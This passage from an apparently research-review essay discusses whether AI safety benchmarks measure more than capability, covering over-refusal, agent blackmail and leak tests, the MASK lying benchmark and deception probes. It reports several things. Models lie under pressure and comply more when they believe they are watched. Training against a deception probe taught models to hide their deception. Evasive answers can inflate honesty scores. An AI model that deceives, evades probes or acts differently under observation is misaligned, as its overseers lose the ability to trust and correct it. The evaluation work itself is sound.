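They also use it as an example of a rule that failed. Early research on corrupted images controlled for ordinary accuracy, as ImageNet-C's relative corruption error does, but later researchers drifted towards measures that simply rise with capability. The drift did happen, but it was incomplete. The CLIP paper, which they cite as evidence of it, is a poor example because it reports effective robustness, which controls for ordinary accuracy. CNS-Bench still reports relative corruption error.

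The result for ImageNet-A fits the benchmark's history, since larger and better-trained networks raised scores on it without any special method. The negative correlation for PGD, a search for harmful changes to an image, is harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues measured PGD robustness on adversarially trained models, many of them copies of the same network trained against changes of different sizes. Stronger adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy and raises robustness, which is enough to produce a negative correlation. The correlation therefore doesn't show how scaling up ordinary models would affect robustness. The near-zero robust accuracy of ordinary CLIP models is better evidence on that question.

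Correlation across models is limited evidence about causes, because developers with more computing power may also spend more on safety training. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the gains, so a benchmark on which capable models do slightly better can have the same correlation as one on which they do much better.

### What later studies found

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure and compared how they rank models. Benchmarks that share a safety concept, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models differently. Those for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The findings held separately for models from before and after October 2024.

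Another study adds two complications to the *Safetywashing* result. First, a test's format mattered more than its subject. When both were fitted together, sharing a scoring format had a coefficient of 0.275 and sharing a concept had 0.138. Second, accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias test that developers report for commercial models, ranked models more like a reasoning test than a bias test. *Safetywashing* had rated only the ambiguous questions in BBQ as distinct from capability. The questions with clear answers had a 76.8% correlation with capability, so the two studies mostly agree.

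Refusal and over-refusal were an exception, since capability explained neither well. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Researchers designed the over-refusal tests to identify models that score well on refusal by refusing too much.

Tests of AI agents, which act through software tools, gave less stable results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that knowledge scores correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary tasks. Their correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models but −0.16 across 40. Two safety benchmarks seemed to trade off across seven models (−0.64), but the correlation vanished across 18 (+0.02). A quarter of random sets of seven models gave a correlation of +0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower. Showing that a new benchmark is independent of capability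 takes far more than seven models.

### A dilemma for the rule

Benchmarks are most likely to outlast methods when scale will solve the problem, because developers no longer need the methods but can still run the test. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are examples. Such benchmarks add little to safety, though, because the improvement would have come anyway. For problems that scale will not solve, the benchmark keeps its value, but researchers also still need the methods, such as adversarial training.

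In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues cite AugMix and the paper behind DeepAugment as examples of targeted progress because these methods improved robustness without necessarily raising general capability. By their own standard this was the right kind of research, but training on web data has since mostly replaced both methods. Progress that is independent of capability when it is made may not remain independent.

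The dilemma is weaker than it first appears, for three reasons. First, a test that scale has largely solved can still detect new damage, as the ImageNet sets did when fine-tuning made CLIP less robust. Second, it can show that a problem is shrinking, so that researchers can work on something else, as Ren and colleagues recommend. Third, researchers may not know in advance whether scale will solve a problem. TruthfulQA's first results, in 2021, suggested that scale made models less truthful.

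Some problems respond to both general scaling and targeted training. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language-model agents, finds that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that safety fine-tuning reduced vulnerability substantially more than general scaling would predict. For such problems, a benchmark and a training method can both stay useful for years.

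### Four questions for a current output

The cases suggest four questions that a funder or researcher could ask about a new benchmark or method:

- Does it need only the model's outputs? If so, it can probably survive a change in how developers build models. The tester still has to fix the conditions. At the Seoul workshop, Noam Brown of OpenAI described two models that scored 82% and 79% on a cyber test, where the small gap hid a large improvement because the older model had thought for longer.
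- Does its validity depend on rules about training data? ImageNet-C's did, and web-scale training defeated its rule. A safer design lets testers generate new items or keeps some of them private.
- Is the problem likely to yield to scale? The best check is to compare many models of different sizes, with a metric that doesn't include accuracy by construction, and to repeat the comparison as new models appear.
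- Can someone restate it for a new setting? Group DRO passes this test, and PAR doesn't.

These questions concern how long a piece of research might stay useful, assuming it is useful now. They don't establish that it is good. For example, a worthless test would pass the first question if it needed only a model's outputs.

### A deception test and an activation probe

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *Safetywashing*, tests whether language models lie under pressure. It puts a model in a situation that rewards a false statement and records what the model says, then asks about the same fact in neutral terms to find out what the model believes. The model lies if its statement differs from its belief, whether or not the belief is true. This measures honesty separately from knowledge, whereas TruthfulQA mixed the two. Across 27 models, the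 computing power used in training correlated 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

The second output is an activation probe like those Google built for Gemini, but meant to detect deception instead of requests for help with cyberattacks. The table applies the four questions to MASK and this probe. The answers are judgements based on the earlier cases, not measurements.

| Question | MASK | Activation probe |
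|---|---|---|
| Only the model's outputs? | Yes, with another model as judge | No |
| Dependent on rules about training data? | Partly | Yes |
| Likely to yield to scale? | Probably not, on evidence up to early 2025 | Probably not, and detection may get harder |
| Possible to restate elsewhere? | Yes, the comparison of S with B | Yes for the recipe, no for a trained probe |

MASK looks likely to last in some form. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) already uses it to test a way of making models more honest, and MASK's creators keep 500 of its 1,500 examples private to detect overfitting. But its honesty score is 1 − P(lie), and evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, has a similar weakness. A model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of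 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of items that are unsafe. With π = 0.527, that is 0.69, which is higher than five real models scored. MASK's users should therefore report how often a model is openly honest as well as how often it lies.

Models may also recognize the test, which is a harder problem. MASK avoids placeholder names such as "John Doe" for this reason. At the Seoul workshop, Lu Wang reported that models complied more with developers' instructions when told they were more likely to be watched. If newer models can identify MASK's prompts, their scores will measure how they behave when they think they are being watched. The prompts would then need replacing, but new ones could still compare what a model believes with what it says.

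A trained probe will probably become obsolete quickly, because it fits one model's internal representation and a new model needs a new probe. Outsiders usually can't build one for a private model. The method is more durable. Developers collect labelled examples, record the model's representations of them and fit a small classifier, and they can do this for any network whose internals they can read. The method may also still be needed if larger models don't become more honest. In these respects, probes resemble adversarial training more than they resemble AugMix.

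The main weakness of probes is a new version of the training-data rule. A probe's reading means less once a model has trained against it, and only the developer knows whether that has happened. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* reports Cundy's finding that penalizing a model through a deception probe, under stronger training pressure, mostly taught the model to hide its deception, either by justifying the cheating or by shifting the activations that the probe reads. At some settings the penalty did produce honest work, so training against a probe isn't always a mistake. At the same meeting, Atticus Geiger of Goodfire said that labelling a direction inside a model "deception" doesn't show that the direction has any effect.

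Tests for probes may therefore outlast the probes. In 2025, Anthropic compared methods for honesty and lie detection in five settings adapted from earlier work, some of which used models fine-tuned to lie. Anyone funding a new probe could ask for results in settings like these, on a model trained to evade the probe, and on inputs unlike the probe's training data, such as the long prompts on which some of Google's Gemini probes failed.
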